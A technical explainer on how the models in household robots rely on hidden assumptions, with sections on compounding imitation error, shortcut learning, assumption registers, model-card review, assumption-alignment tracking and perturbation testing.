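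Laser and infrared sensors send out light and work out distance from what comes back, on the assumption that it bounced straight off the nearest surface. Glass and mirrors break this assumption. Most of the light passes through a clean glass door, so the sensor may measure the distance to the wall behind it and the robot may drive into the glass. A mirror reflects the light to other parts of the room, so a vacuum facing a mirrored wardrobe can map a second bedroom inside the wardrobe and try to clean it.

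### Planners

A classical planner works from a list of objects and treats anything missing from the list as absent. Suppose the list for a dishwasher job includes the mugs, the racks and the door, but the robot's perception system has missed a chopping board leaning on the lower rack. The planner produces a correct plan for a machine without a chopping board, and the rack jams when the robot pushes it in. The plan looks correct unless the tester compares its object list with the real kitchen.

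Planners also assume that actions have their stated effects. In the planner's description, "close the door" changes the door's state from open to closed. If a fork stops the latch from catching, the planner will record the door as closed while it is still slightly open, and later steps will rely on that error. A planner that checks each effect with the camera before continuing is much safer, though the check then depends on perception.

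A language model that writes plans has the same weaknesses, but the objects it considers and the effects it expects are harder to inspect because it may never write them down. For example, it might write "wipe the table, then put the flowers back" without including a step to move the flowers.

### Language models

A language model may assume that an instruction refers to something the robot can find. If someone says "put my glasses in the bedroom" when their reading glasses are in the car, the model might pick the closest match and have the robot take two wine glasses to the bedroom. Language models learn from text in which most requests make sense, and their training usually rewards helpful answers, so the model may act on a request when it should ask a question. A tester can check for this by asking the robot for things that aren't there.

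Language models also fill gaps in an instruction with common practice. If told to "wash the pans", a model may well put them in the dishwasher, because many households do. That would strip the seasoning from a cast-iron pan and let it rust. In a kosher kitchen, the common practice of putting all the clean plates in one cupboard would mix the dishes for meat with those for dairy. The model can't infer such rules from a picture of the kitchen, so somebody has to tell it the rules and then check that it still follows them after the next update.

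A VLA that starts from a VLM also depends on having kept the VLM's general knowledge. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 VLAs with different mixtures of data. They found that training only on robot data eroded what the VLM had learned about images and language. Adding ordinary image-and-text data made the robots better at following instructions, including rephrased ones such as "the handle with soft bristles" for a brush. In a home, a VLA that has lost this knowledge might respond correctly to "pick up the brush" but not to an owner who calls it "the thing for the bottles".

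The wording of instructions matters for world models too. 1X's *From Video to Action* (2026) reports a test in which NEO had to scrub a dish. Only the full model, trained on first-person human video and detailed captions written by a VLM, ever succeeded. Versions that lacked either the video or the captions misinterpreted the instruction. If an owner gives short, casual commands, another model may therefore need to expand them into detailed descriptions like those used in training.

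### Policies learned from demonstrations

Most household policies learn from recordings of people controlling a robot. They work best when the robot and the objects are in positions like those in the recordings. If every demonstrator began with the dishwasher door fully open, the policy has no example of what to do with a half-open door. 1X claims that its Redwood model can pick up new objects in unfamiliar places. This would widen the range of situations the model can handle, but it doesn't cover every way a home can differ from the recordings.

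The camera must also be mounted where it was during training. A policy learns which hand movement goes with a mug at a certain spot in the image, and that relationship changes when the camera moves. Recalibrating may fix a modular robot's coordinates, but a policy that works directly from images may not use the calibration.

Action scaling is easy to overlook. Many policies output numbers between −1 and 1, which other software converts into distances or joint angles. If 1 means 4 cm, an output of 0.5 moves the hand 2 cm. If an update changes the scale to 5 cm, the same output moves it 2.5 cm. The policy can correct some of the excess using the next image, but the hand may already have knocked over a glass.

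#### Compounding error

A policy's mistakes can lead it into states that were not in its training data. The simplest training method is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce the demonstrator's movement at each recorded moment. The network can have a very low error rate on new recordings, but those recordings contain only states that a competent demonstrator reached. Once the policy makes a mistake such as nudging a cup against the edge of the rack, that error rate no longer applies.

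In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that when a policy is trained to imitate demonstrations, the expected number of wrong movements can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, and in states the demonstrator would reach, the policy makes a wrong movement with probability ε at each step. If the policy recovered at once from every mistake, it would make εT wrong movements on average.

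In the worst case it never recovers, and every step after the first mistake is wrong as well. The chance that the first mistake happens at step t is at most ε. It spoils that step and all the later ones, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all the possible first mistakes gives a limit on the expected cost:

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

This cost is at most εT². Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that it does grow quadratically with T in some problems.

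A policy that produces five movements a second produces 100 in the 20 seconds it takes to put a cup away. Suppose it makes one mistake per thousand movements.

| Length of task | Steps (T) | Expected wrong steps with instant recovery | Worst case without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 100 | 0.1 | about 5 |
| 40 seconds | 200 | 0.2 | about 20 |

Doubling a task's length quadruples the worst-case number of wrong steps, until it reaches the total number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore gives the bound as the smaller of T and εT². For a policy that is right 99% of the time on recordings, εT² is already 100 for the 20-second task, which has only 100 steps, so the bound doesn't rule out the policy getting every step wrong.

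This is partly why a maker's training results don't reliably predict how well its robot will perform in homes. According to 1X, the error that imitation learning minimises typically doesn't correlate with real-world success, so it doesn't help the company choose between checkpoints.

The square depends partly on how one counts errors. If all that matters is whether the cup ends up in the rack, a rollout can fail only once, however many wrong steps it contains. The chance of at least one mistake is at most εT, which is 10% for the 20-second task and 20% for the longer one.

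The bound also depends on how easily a mistake can be corrected. Ross and colleagues showed that it falls to uεT if a single mistake adds at most u units when the demonstrator takes over afterwards. With u = 5, the bound for the 20-second task is 0.5 units. However, ε must now be the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, including the awkward ones. Their method, DAgger, runs the policy, records what the demonstrator would have done in each state it reached, and retrains the policy on the enlarged collection. A robot that has caught a cup on the rack would thus get an example of how to free it. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case DAgger can't improve on behaviour cloning.

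*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) narrows the result further. It studies training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the demonstrator's choice, and proves that the number of demonstrations needed for a given performance doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. The proof requires that the total reward has a fixed limit, the same network controls every step, and some setting of that network could reproduce the demonstrator. If there is a cost at every step and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, the number grows linearly with the length of the task instead of quadratically.

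This is less reassuring for a robot arm, because joint angles are continuous and a policy will almost never output exactly the demonstrator's angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if each step made a deviation 3% larger, 1 mm would become 19 mm after 100 steps. The error can grow exponentially even in some systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states avoid the problem, and more complex policies can avoid it in stable systems. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from an expert's ordinary demonstrations can rule it out.

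One such complex policy outputs a chunk, a short series of movements that the robot carries out before the policy processes a new image. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if small errors shrink by themselves while the chunk runs. They argue that a low-level controller makes errors shrink by pulling the hand towards each commanded position. For less stable systems, they recommend adding small random disturbances while the demonstrator works, so that the recordings include corrections.

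*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tests whether errors shrink during a chunk by adding small errors to robot movements in 12 simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and turning on a tap. In most states, it was unclear whether the errors grew or shrank. In the rest, they grew more often than they shrank, and letting the policy respond to new images seldom turned growth into clear shrinkage. The median growth rate corresponds to a deviation about 24% larger after 24 steps for moving a can, and about 50% larger for the harder "square" task. These figures don't extend to longer periods, because most of the growth came early. The paper is a single-author preprint based on simulation, but it gives a good reason not to assume that a robot's small errors will fade.

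Chunks may also help for other reasons. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that on 90 simulated tasks, a policy that chose one movement at a time from a slightly old image did as well as one that used chunks. They conclude that predicting from older images reduces compounding error and captures delays in how people move. They also found that a chunked policy has some of the robustness of several policies combined. Since the explanation is unsettled, a tester should treat a change in chunk length as a change to the policy, even if the checkpoint is the same.

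#### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning can also make a policy fail in states that look familiar. It happens when a model learns to rely on a feature that accompanied the right answer in training but has nothing to do with the task. For example, a policy might use the background or the camera position and ignore the object and the instruction.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) produced this failure in a real robot. They trained the policy π0 further on two sets of demonstrations, one pairing camera position A with instruction C and the other pairing position B with instruction D. When they gave the robot instruction D from camera position A, it carried out instruction C. The camera position had predicted the right task throughout training, so the policy could select the task without using the instruction.

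Large collections of robot data have the same problem. Xing and colleagues examined Open X-Embodiment, which contains over a million recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory tends to record a few tasks in a few settings, so the background often reveals the task. The researchers told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three kept trying to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different laboratory's recordings.

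They also derived a formula for how strongly an irrelevant feature, such as camera position, predicts a relevant one, such as the object's position. For two sets of recordings with no camera or object positions in common, the score is 4/(C + 4), where C measures the variety within the two sets, in bits. A score of 1 means that each feature fully determines the other. If each set has one camera position and one object position, C is 0 and the score is 1. If each has four camera positions and four object positions, all equally common, C is 8 and the score falls to one third. Variety within each set weakens the shortcut. Overlap between the sets also weakens it, because a camera position that appears in both no longer identifies the task.

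Suppose a maker records demonstrations of "wipe the table" in flats with wooden tables and "clear the table" in an office with white ones. A family with a white table asks the robot to wipe it, and the robot starts clearing the plates. It might do the same for every request made at that table. Tests in the maker's own flats and office would never reveal this, because the table always matches the instruction. To find the problem, a tester has to give each instruction at the other table.

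### Whole-body controllers

Makers commonly train whole-body controllers in simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without damage. The simulator varies conditions such as floor friction, the weight the robot carries and the strength of its motors. The controller learns to cope with conditions within the simulated range and may fail outside it.

A foot slips when the sideways force on it, divided by the downward force, exceeds the floor's friction coefficient. A step that needs a ratio of 0.3 will hold on dry tile with a coefficient of 0.6 but slip on soapy tile with a coefficient of 0.2. A controller trained only on dry floors may keep its normal stride on a wet bathroom floor and fall, while one trained on slippery floors may take shorter steps that need less friction.

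Carrying a load changes the robot's balance. If a 30 kg robot holds a 5 kg laundry basket 40 cm in front of its body, the combined centre of mass moves forward by almost 6 cm, so the robot has to lean back. A controller trained only with loads up to 2 kg may correct too little. Wet laundry makes the load harder to predict because the same basket can weigh twice as much.

Motor performance also changes with use. A motor may deliver less torque than the simulated one when it is hot or the battery is nearly empty, so a robot that climbs the stairs safely in the morning could stumble after an hour of housework. 1X has trained NEO's controller to kneel, lie down and get back up for chores on the floor, such as cleaning a carpet stain. Getting up probably loads the legs more than walking does, so a tester should repeat that movement after a long session.

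### Video world models

A video world model trained on videos of people is useful for controlling a robot only if the robot can do roughly what people do. 1X says its robot NEO meets this condition because its body is humanlike and compliant, meaning it gives way when pushed. According to the company, NEO's friction, inertia and contact with objects are often similar enough to a person's that what the model learned from human video applies to the robot.

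This is plausible for sliding a door or picking up a bag of crisps. It is less plausible for tasks that depend on force, because a video shows where a hand goes but not how hard it grips. A person opening a jam jar squeezes harder when the lid slips, but the hand may look the same on film. A robot that copies only the visible motion could slide its hand around the lid without turning it.

1X says a robot can use a generated video only if it matches the robot's own camera view and preserves distances. The movements must also stay within the limits of the robot's joints and motors, and objects must obey physics, so a cup can't jump from the counter to the shelf. General video models often fail to meet these requirements, which is why 1X trained its model further on recordings of NEO. Almost all of those recordings show picking and placing on tables with the hands in view. A sock under a bed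 looks very different from those scenes, so success there would depend heavily on what the model learned from human video.

1X also reports that the generated videos tend to be too optimistic about whether a task will succeed. One example is NEO's reaching errors, which the company attributes to weak depth estimates. In a single image, a toy mug 30 cm away can look the same as a full-size mug 60 cm away, and the usual size of mugs is the only clue to which distance is right.

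Better spatial information seems to help. In *SG-VLA*, Tu, Shukla and colleagues (2026) gave a VLA depth images and a second camera view in simulated homes, and also trained it to estimate things like the target object's position. Average success rose from 60% to 73%. The policy is a different kind from NEO's, and the gain comes from all the changes combined, so the study doesn't show how much depth images alone would help NEO.

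Predictions also get worse the further ahead they reach. 1X cites earlier research in which this happened quickly with learned models. When a model builds each prediction on the one before, an early error carries forward, much as it does in a policy. A model that correctly predicts the first few seconds of stacking plates could be badly wrong about the position of the tenth plate.

### Assumptions that span models

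Some conditions apply to the connection between two models. The most common is that one model's output stays within the range the next was trained on or designed for. Suppose a planner ignores any object that the detector reports with less than 80% confidence. If a new detector finds more cups than the old one but scores them around 70%, the planner will ignore them and the robot will leave them on the table.

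A policy can also send a whole-body controller commands outside the range it was trained on. Redwood sends NEO's controller target joint positions and a pelvis speed, through the same interface a remote operator uses. If the controller was trained only on speeds up to 1 metre a second, a policy that learned to move quickly to the front door could request a higher speed. A limit on the requested speed would prevent this, and a tester should ask whether there is one.

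A policy can also depend on how the controller carries out its commands. Many controllers pull each joint towards its target with a force that grows with the remaining distance, and the gain sets how steeply it grows. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the gain affects the growth of a cloned policy's errors. If a maker lowers the gain to make the arm softer around children, an arm holding a heavy plate may stop lower than the policy's training data would suggest, and the plate may catch on the rack. The policy's old test results no longer apply after such a change, even though its checkpoint is the same.

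In 1X's research policy, the inverse dynamics model was trained on real recordings but receives generated video from the video model. A generated mug, unlike a real one, might change shape slightly from frame to frame, and the resulting arm movement could be wrong. 1X tests for this when it chooses between versions of the video model. It passes each version's videos through the inverse dynamics model and compares the resulting movements with those in the original recording. This tests the two models together, but a version that does well on the recorded scenes could still generate unusable frames in a kitchen unlike any of them.

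## Writing assumptions down so that they can be checked

Nobody can check the claim that a robot "works in any home", because it doesn't specify a task or a condition. If the robot drops a cup in a dim kitchen, its maker can always reply that the kitchen was unusually dim. An assumption register is a table that settles such questions in advance by listing each model's assumptions, the range in which each holds, how to check it and what happens if it fails.

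### From a claim to an entry

Suppose a maker claims that its robot can pick up cups in any home. This depends on several models, so the tester takes them one at a time. The cup detector needs enough light, and the maker's test records show how much it had. With made-up numbers, the entry might look like this:

- **Model:** cup detector, checkpoint 14
- **Condition:** the light on the counter is similar to the light in the tests
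- **Tested range:** 150 to 800 lux (the unit of illumination), with at least 95% of cups found at each level
- **Signal:** the camera image is darker than it was at 150 lux or brighter than at 800
- **Check and frequency:** the robot measures image brightness before each pick-up, and the owner uses a light meter on arrival and after changing a lamp
- **Response:** the robot asks for more or less light and leaves the cup alone until the brightness is back in range

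The detector may work over a wider range than the one tested. For example, it might find cups well at 100 lux, but no one has tested it at that light level.

The signal that an assumption has failed has to come before the damage, so a broken cup is too late. It should also come from something other than the model being checked. A detector can be highly confident about a wrong label, so its own confidence is a poor signal.

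The response depends on what the robot is doing. Stopping is reasonable before a pick-up, but a robot already carrying hot coffee should put it down first.

Engineers can write some conditions so precisely that a program can evaluate them. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true of a measurement and when. One of the paper's examples is "eventually reach a charger within 60 time steps". A condition for the cup might be that brightness stays in range until the gripper has closed.

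### Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

Summaries of training data contain many unstated assumptions. *GR00T N1.7*, a card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a version of Nvidia's VLA that its uploader trained further to flatten T-shirts. The training set has 200 recordings that average about eight seconds each and total under 28 minutes (41,464 frames at 25 frames a second). The robot had two arms with six joints and a gripper each, one fixed camera and a camera on each hand. Training also varied the brightness of the images, probably by up to 30%. A tester can record each of these facts as an assumption to check. For example, the recordings don't cover a shirt that takes a minute to untangle.

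Interface specifications give the units, ranges and rates that one program expects from another. Some mismatches are obvious. If a policy sends 40 movements at a time to a program that expects 50, the software may crash at the first step. A wrong scale is more dangerous because the robot keeps running but reaches too far, so the register needs a row for scale.

Research papers sometimes state their assumptions, and searching for "we assume" finds them quickly. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping* assumes that the robot already knows the floor plan and the fixed furniture, since SLAM can supply them, and that it has a known model of its own motion. For a robot in a home, these assumptions become two questions in the register: has any furniture moved, and does the robot still move as the model predicts?

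Failure reports reveal conditions that designers missed. When NEO nearly fell at the dishwasher, as SMARTmania reported, it was under remote control, so its policy wasn't at fault. But the table of assumptions could include a row for the whole-body controller on how hard the robot can push a door before it loses its balance.

Hazard analysis starts with a possible harm and works backwards. For coffee to scald a child, the robot must be carrying a full cup, the cup must tip and the child must be within reach. Preventing this may depend on the detector identifying the liquid, the policy keeping the cup level and the robot stopping when a child approaches. Analysts can also ask what happens if each message between two programs is missing, late, too large or too small. For example, a late "child nearby" message could be as serious as a missing one.

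### What existing formats record and omit

Engineers already use several kinds of document for assumptions, but none was designed for a household robot with several models.

| Format | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model's purpose, training data, test results and limits | The robot's other models, cameras and settings |
| Dataset datasheet | Why and how people collected a dataset, what it contains and suitable uses | What a model learned from the data |
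| Operational design domain | The conditions in which an automated vehicle should operate, such as road type, weather and speed | Which model needs each condition |
| Assume-guarantee contract | What a component needs from its surroundings and what it delivers in return | Conditions that are hard to define, such as "ordinary clutter" |
| Assurance case | A claim about the system, with the argument and evidence for it | Often, who checks the evidence again after a change |

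An operational design domain for a home robot might read "dry indoor floors, thresholds up to 12 mm, no stairs". An owner can understand this and compare it with a new flat. But if the flat has a 15 mm threshold, the owner can't tell whether the 12 mm limit comes from the wheels, the mapping program or just a lack of tests.

Contracts are better for connections between models. Suppose the detector guarantees a cup's position to within 1 cm if the light is above 150 lux and the camera is correctly aligned. The grasping program assumes an error of at most 2 cm, so the detector's guarantee is sufficient. If a knock tilts the camera and adds 3 cm of error, the total could reach 4 cm and the grasp could fail, even though the detector is as accurate as before. A trained detector will occasionally exceed 1 cm of error even when both conditions hold, so the contract should include a success rate.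 With an end-to-end policy, contracts can cover only the network's inputs and outputs.

An assurance case can connect all this in a single argument. Its main claim might be "the robot won't scald anyone", with supporting claims about cup detection, grip and stopping distance, each backed by tests. This makes gaps easier to spot. But people who set out to argue that a robot is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't, so someone else should try to refute the case.

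### One model card, line by line

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) is the model card for a VLA that runs on the robot itself. The table covers the card in order.

| Line in the card | Content | What a tester still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A VLA for "a wide range of tasks, scenes, and multiple robot types" | Which tasks, scenes and robots? |
| Inputs | Text, images and the robot's own joint data | How many cameras, and where? |
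| Outputs | Actions as numbers | In what units, and how often? |
| Architecture | Gemini Robotics 1.5 technology and Google's Gemma models | Which Gemma model, and what size? |
| Training data | Images, text, and robot sensor and action data | How much, from which robots and homes? |
| Data processing | Removal of duplicates, safety and quality filtering | What did the filters remove? |
| Training hardware and software | Google's own chips and programming tools | Nothing that affects a home |
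| Distribution | Selected testers only | Does the robot's maker have access? |
| Evaluation | Tests in simulation and on robots, with two graphs | Which tasks, and how many rollouts? |
| Intended use | A base for various tasks on two-armed robots | Has anyone tested it with one arm? |
| Known limitations | Weak on tasks unlike its training data and on robots with many joints | Which tasks count as unlike the data? |
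| Safety | Tests mainly on standing two-armed robots, with advice on other safeguards | What were the collision rates? |

The main limitation Google DeepMind lists on the card is that the model has trouble with tasks outside its training distribution. But the card describes the training data too generally for a reader to tell whether a particular task, such as loading a dishwasher, falls outside that distribution.

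The graphs contain the only performance figures. Google DeepMind trained the model further on two robots that were new to it. With the most training shown, it succeeded 53.3% of the time on the SO101, a small low-cost arm, and 75.6% on a robot from the company Dexmate. The previous version reached 6.7% and 33.3%. This is a large improvement, but nearly half the attempts on the SO101 still failed. The card doesn't give the number of attempts. Its SO101 percentages all correspond to fractions of 15, and if the 53.3% was 8 successes out of 15, the true rate could be from 27% to 79% (at 95% confidence). Google DeepMind claims on its product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, that the model adapts to new robots with fewer than 200 examples. A buyer should ask what success rate the company counts as adapting.

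The safety line is the most useful for a register because it puts mobile robots and whole-body control outside the card's scope. It also advises makers to add a reasoning model that checks whether a request is safe, hardware safety mechanisms, and low-level controllers for balance, force and collision avoidance. Each safeguard needs its own row in the register.

The reasoning model has a separate card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for the model's limitations. It also tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Carrying hot pans in a family kitchen might well count as such work. The robot's maker can still use the model as an extra check, but the register should include a safeguard that works without the model.

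Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives a better example of a tested range, breaking down an older model's progress scores by what changed. The score was 0.83 under familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different and 0.54 when the task needed new movements. This suggests that, after a house move, a drawer dishwasher needs more testing than a kitchen with different tiles. The card for On-Device 2 has no such breakdown. Its description is almost the same as the one in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), so a tester can't use it to tell the versions apart.

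A small uploader can be more specific. robocurve's *GR00T N1.7*, the card for another version of Nvidia's VLA, limits its claims to three groups of tasks, involving blocks, boxes and charging, so a buyer would know not to expect evidence about laundry. robocurve also says that it compared the model's movements only with recorded ones and has no results from a real robot.

### Assumption-alignment tracking

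Some register checks can run continuously on the robot. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, introduced assumption-alignment tracking (AAT), in which small programs check a robot's assumptions and a model uses the results to predict its performance. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, describe the full method:

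1. The designers list the assumptions behind each of the robot's decision-making programs. Some concern inputs, such as a clear camera image, and others concern outputs, such as a map that stays consistent.
2. They write an alignment checker for each assumption, a program that measures how well it holds. They add a few progress checkers, such as average speed, to catch problems that the list missed.
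3. The robot smooths the alignment results over time, giving 70% of the weight to the newest reading and 30% to the previous smoothed value.
4. It searches recordings of earlier runs for the moments with the most similar results. For each moment, it looks up how much longer the rest of the run took than planned.
5. It uses these delays to predict whether it will finish on time.

The prediction for each similar moment is

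total time = t + P × η

where t is the time already used, P is the planned remaining time if every assumption holds, and η is the actual remaining time in the earlier run divided by the planned one. Suppose a robot has used 60 seconds, plans to need another 100 and has a limit of 220. Three similar moments have η values of 1, 1.5 and 3, which predict totals of 160, 210 and 360 seconds. If their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with more weight for closer matches, the predicted chance of success is 0.5 + 0.3, or 80%.

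#### Experiments

Cao and colleagues tested AAT on three tasks. In the first, a simulated robot had to reach its charger in four mazes, with 41 runs in each. The researchers degraded the camera image and changed the wheels' speed or made them drift. They trained the predictor on two mazes and tested it on the other two. In every maze, runs with more violated assumptions took longer (correlations between 0.78 and 0.89).

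The second task used a simpler simulated maze in which the robot had false information about, for example, walls or permitted moves. The researchers trained the predictor on runs with at most one piece of false information and tested it on runs with two. In the third task, a real Sawyer arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. The researchers did 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and changed the camera settings in 20 of each.

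By halfway through the allowed time, AAT distinguished successes from failures well in all three tasks. Alignment checkers gave useful predictions much earlier than progress checkers on the charger and block tasks, where the camera showed the whole scene.

When the researchers suddenly made the simulated robot's wheels drift at least twice as much as in any training run, the checkers detected the change, but AAT kept predicting success for a long time because it had no similar failure for comparison. In another test, a person moved each block just as the Sawyer arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects malfunctioned, so AAT predicted success when it used only the alignment checkers. With the progress checkers included, it predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds. A register should therefore include at least one general measure of progress, such as how long a pick-up takes.

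The checkers take a lot of work to write. For the charger task, AAT took over 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the robot's own programs. Checkers for the sensors alone took much less work and still predicted well. However, the researchers had no working check for a misaligned camera in either task that used a camera, and they found misalignment hard to detect in real time on the Sawyer. In a home, where anyone can knock the camera, a tester would need a separate check, such as having the robot locate a printed marker at a known position.

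The predicted probabilities also need checking, because an uncorrected "80% likely to succeed" may be far from the actual success rate. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023), a later study of the Sawyer data, reports an average gap of 24.4 percentage points between predicted and actual success rates. A second model, trained to judge whether each AAT prediction was correct, gave probabilities that were off by only 2.6 points. A standard correction of the original probabilities reduced their gap to 1.8 points but barely improved AAT's ability to tell successes from failures.

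AAT can also help someone decide what to fix. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) uses it to recalculate the chance of success as if one violated assumption held. In a simulated block task, the predicted chance was 5%, but would have been 75% if the robot could grip the blocks in the target area. The predictor was based on just 66 simulated trials, and the researchers haven't tested whether such explanations help users.

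#### Does it work for end-to-end networks?

AAT can monitor the inputs and outputs of an end-to-end policy. Designers can still measure image brightness, camera position, joint speed and time per task, and the success of the sensor checkers suggests that this is worthwhile. But the method only works if designers know what their programs depend on. In the shortcut-learning experiment by Xing and colleagues, a policy chose its task by camera position and ignored the instruction. A checker for camera position is easy to write, but only after someone discovers that the policy depends on it.

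Israelsen and Ahmed (2024) object more broadly, in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, that a sophisticated robot can depend on an enormous number of assumptions and that capturing and validating them all is generally hard. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that doing so may be infeasible, especially for a designer who combines ready-made programs, as many makers of household robots do.

Pedersen and Crandall (2025), in *Automated Feature Engineering for Contextual Bandits via AATention Transfer Learning*, tried to reduce the work of writing checkers by hand. They trained a small neural network to produce the checkers' values from the current state and text descriptions of a program and its surroundings. They applied it to games and currency trading, not robots. The network learned from handwritten checkers, so it may copy their omissions.

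AAT also needs examples of failure, which families won't want to supply. *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot* (Cao, Crandall and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses data from safe runs to detect unusual conditions. This could show that a kitchen is unusual, but not whether the robot will drop a cup there.

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) treats precise, general specifications for monitoring complex robots as a goal for future research. For now, AAT can check assumptions about an end-to-end robot's sensors, body and progress, and learned failure detectors may catch some problems that no written assumption covers.

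### A register for a move between flats

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm moves with its owner from one flat to another. All numbers in this register are illustrative.

| Model | Condition | Tested range | Signal of a violation | Check and frequency | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAM | The map matches the flat | At least 80% of laser readings within 5 cm of the map | Less than 80% match for 10 seconds | Robot: continuously. Owner: make a new map after every move | Stop and ask for a new map |
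| Object detector | The light is similar to the tests | 150 to 800 lux | Image too dark or too bright | Robot: before each pick-up. Owner: light meter in each room, day and evening | Ask for a change of light or skip the room |
| Language model | Each room name refers to one place on the current map | Up to eight rooms with different names | Name missing or used twice | Robot: at every request. Owner: ten test requests after a move or update | Ask which room the owner means |
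| Pick-up policy | The surface is as high as in the demonstrations | 70 to 92 cm | Measured height outside the range | Robot: before each pick-up. Owner: tape measure after a move | Leave objects there until tests succeed |
| Base controller | The wheels can cross the threshold with a load | Up to 12 mm, carrying up to 1 kg | Body tilts more than 4° | Robot: continuously. Owner: measure each threshold after a move | Back away slowly and avoid the doorway |

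The new flat is two floors up and has the same floor plan. The old map matches 85% of the laser readings, so the SLAM signal isn't triggered, even though the nursery is now where the study was. The owner's check catches this because it depends on the move, not the signal. Once the owner has made a new map and named the rooms, the robot responds to a request for "the study" by asking which room the owner means, instead of going into the nursery.

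The owner then measures the flat. The dining table is 74 cm high and gets 300 lux in the evening, so the robot can clear it if the route is also within range. The kitchen counter is 94 cm high, 2 cm above the tested range, so the robot should leave it alone for now. The hall gets only 60 lux after dark, so the robot shouldn't pick up shoes there at that time until someone installs a brighter lamp. The bathroom threshold is 18 mm high, so the owner marks that door as closed.

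If the robot later succeeds in 20 out of 20 supervised pick-ups at the counter, the owner could extend the range to 94 cm, although 20 attempts can't rule out occasional failures. The new entry should include the date, the checkpoint and the objects used. Success with plastic cups is little evidence that the robot can pick up a full wine glass, and a new checkpoint would need its own tests.

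## Testing one changed condition at a time

A perturbation test finds the limits of a tested range, such as 150 to 800 lux, by keeping the task the same, changing one condition and comparing success rates. Suppose a robot puts a cup in the rack in 19 of 20 rollouts under the ceiling light but in only 8 of 20 under a small lamp. If the cup, counter, instruction and starting pose were the same, the robot's success depends on the light.

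### Setting up the comparison

A robot that often fails under the lamp may fail just as often in good light, so the unchanged rollouts matter as much as the changed ones. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore matches every changed rollout in its simulator with an unchanged one that has the same task and starting conditions. In a kitchen, a tester can mark the cup's positions with tape to repeat them under both lights, and alternate between the lights so that a draining battery affects both sets of results equally.

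Twenty rollouts per condition reveal only large effects. Even if the light made no difference, results as far apart as 18 and 12 successes out of 20 would come up about 6% of the time.

Testing several strengths of the same change also helps. Chen and colleagues blurred the camera images at three levels. The VLA OpenVLA-OFT kept 60% of its normal success with mild blur, 29% with medium blur and 2% with strong blur. Another VLA, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three levels. A test with mild blur alone would have made the two look similar.

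The changed task must still be possible. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hardware faults, checked that each condition could be solved by at least one of its policies or by a controller that knew about the fault. In a home, a person can check this by teleoperating the robot, using only its cameras to see. If the operator can't find the cup in the dark, the policy can be expected to fail too.

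Success rates can miss effects of a changed condition. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports that changed conditions can alter how a policy moves even in rollouts that succeed. A tester should therefore also time each rollout and note near misses, such as a cup that scrapes the edge of the rack.

### Which conditions to change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible changes into seven factors and applies them to LIBERO, a widely used benchmark in which a simulated arm does tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The last column gives the average drop in success rate, in percentage points, for the ten VLAs tested.

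| Factor | Change in the simulator | Similar test at home | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | Distance, position and direction of the fixed camera | Have the robot start further to the left | 62 |
| Robot's starting pose | Joint angles of the arm | Start with the arm raised | 60 |
| Sensor noise | Blurred or distorted images | Put a smudged clear film over the lens | 40 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target moved or turned | Add clutter, then separately move the cup | 30 |
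| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | Use an evening lamp | 30 |
| Wording | Longer or less direct instructions | Ask for "the thing I drink coffee from" | 25 |
| Background | Textures of the walls and table | Put a cloth on the counter | 23 |

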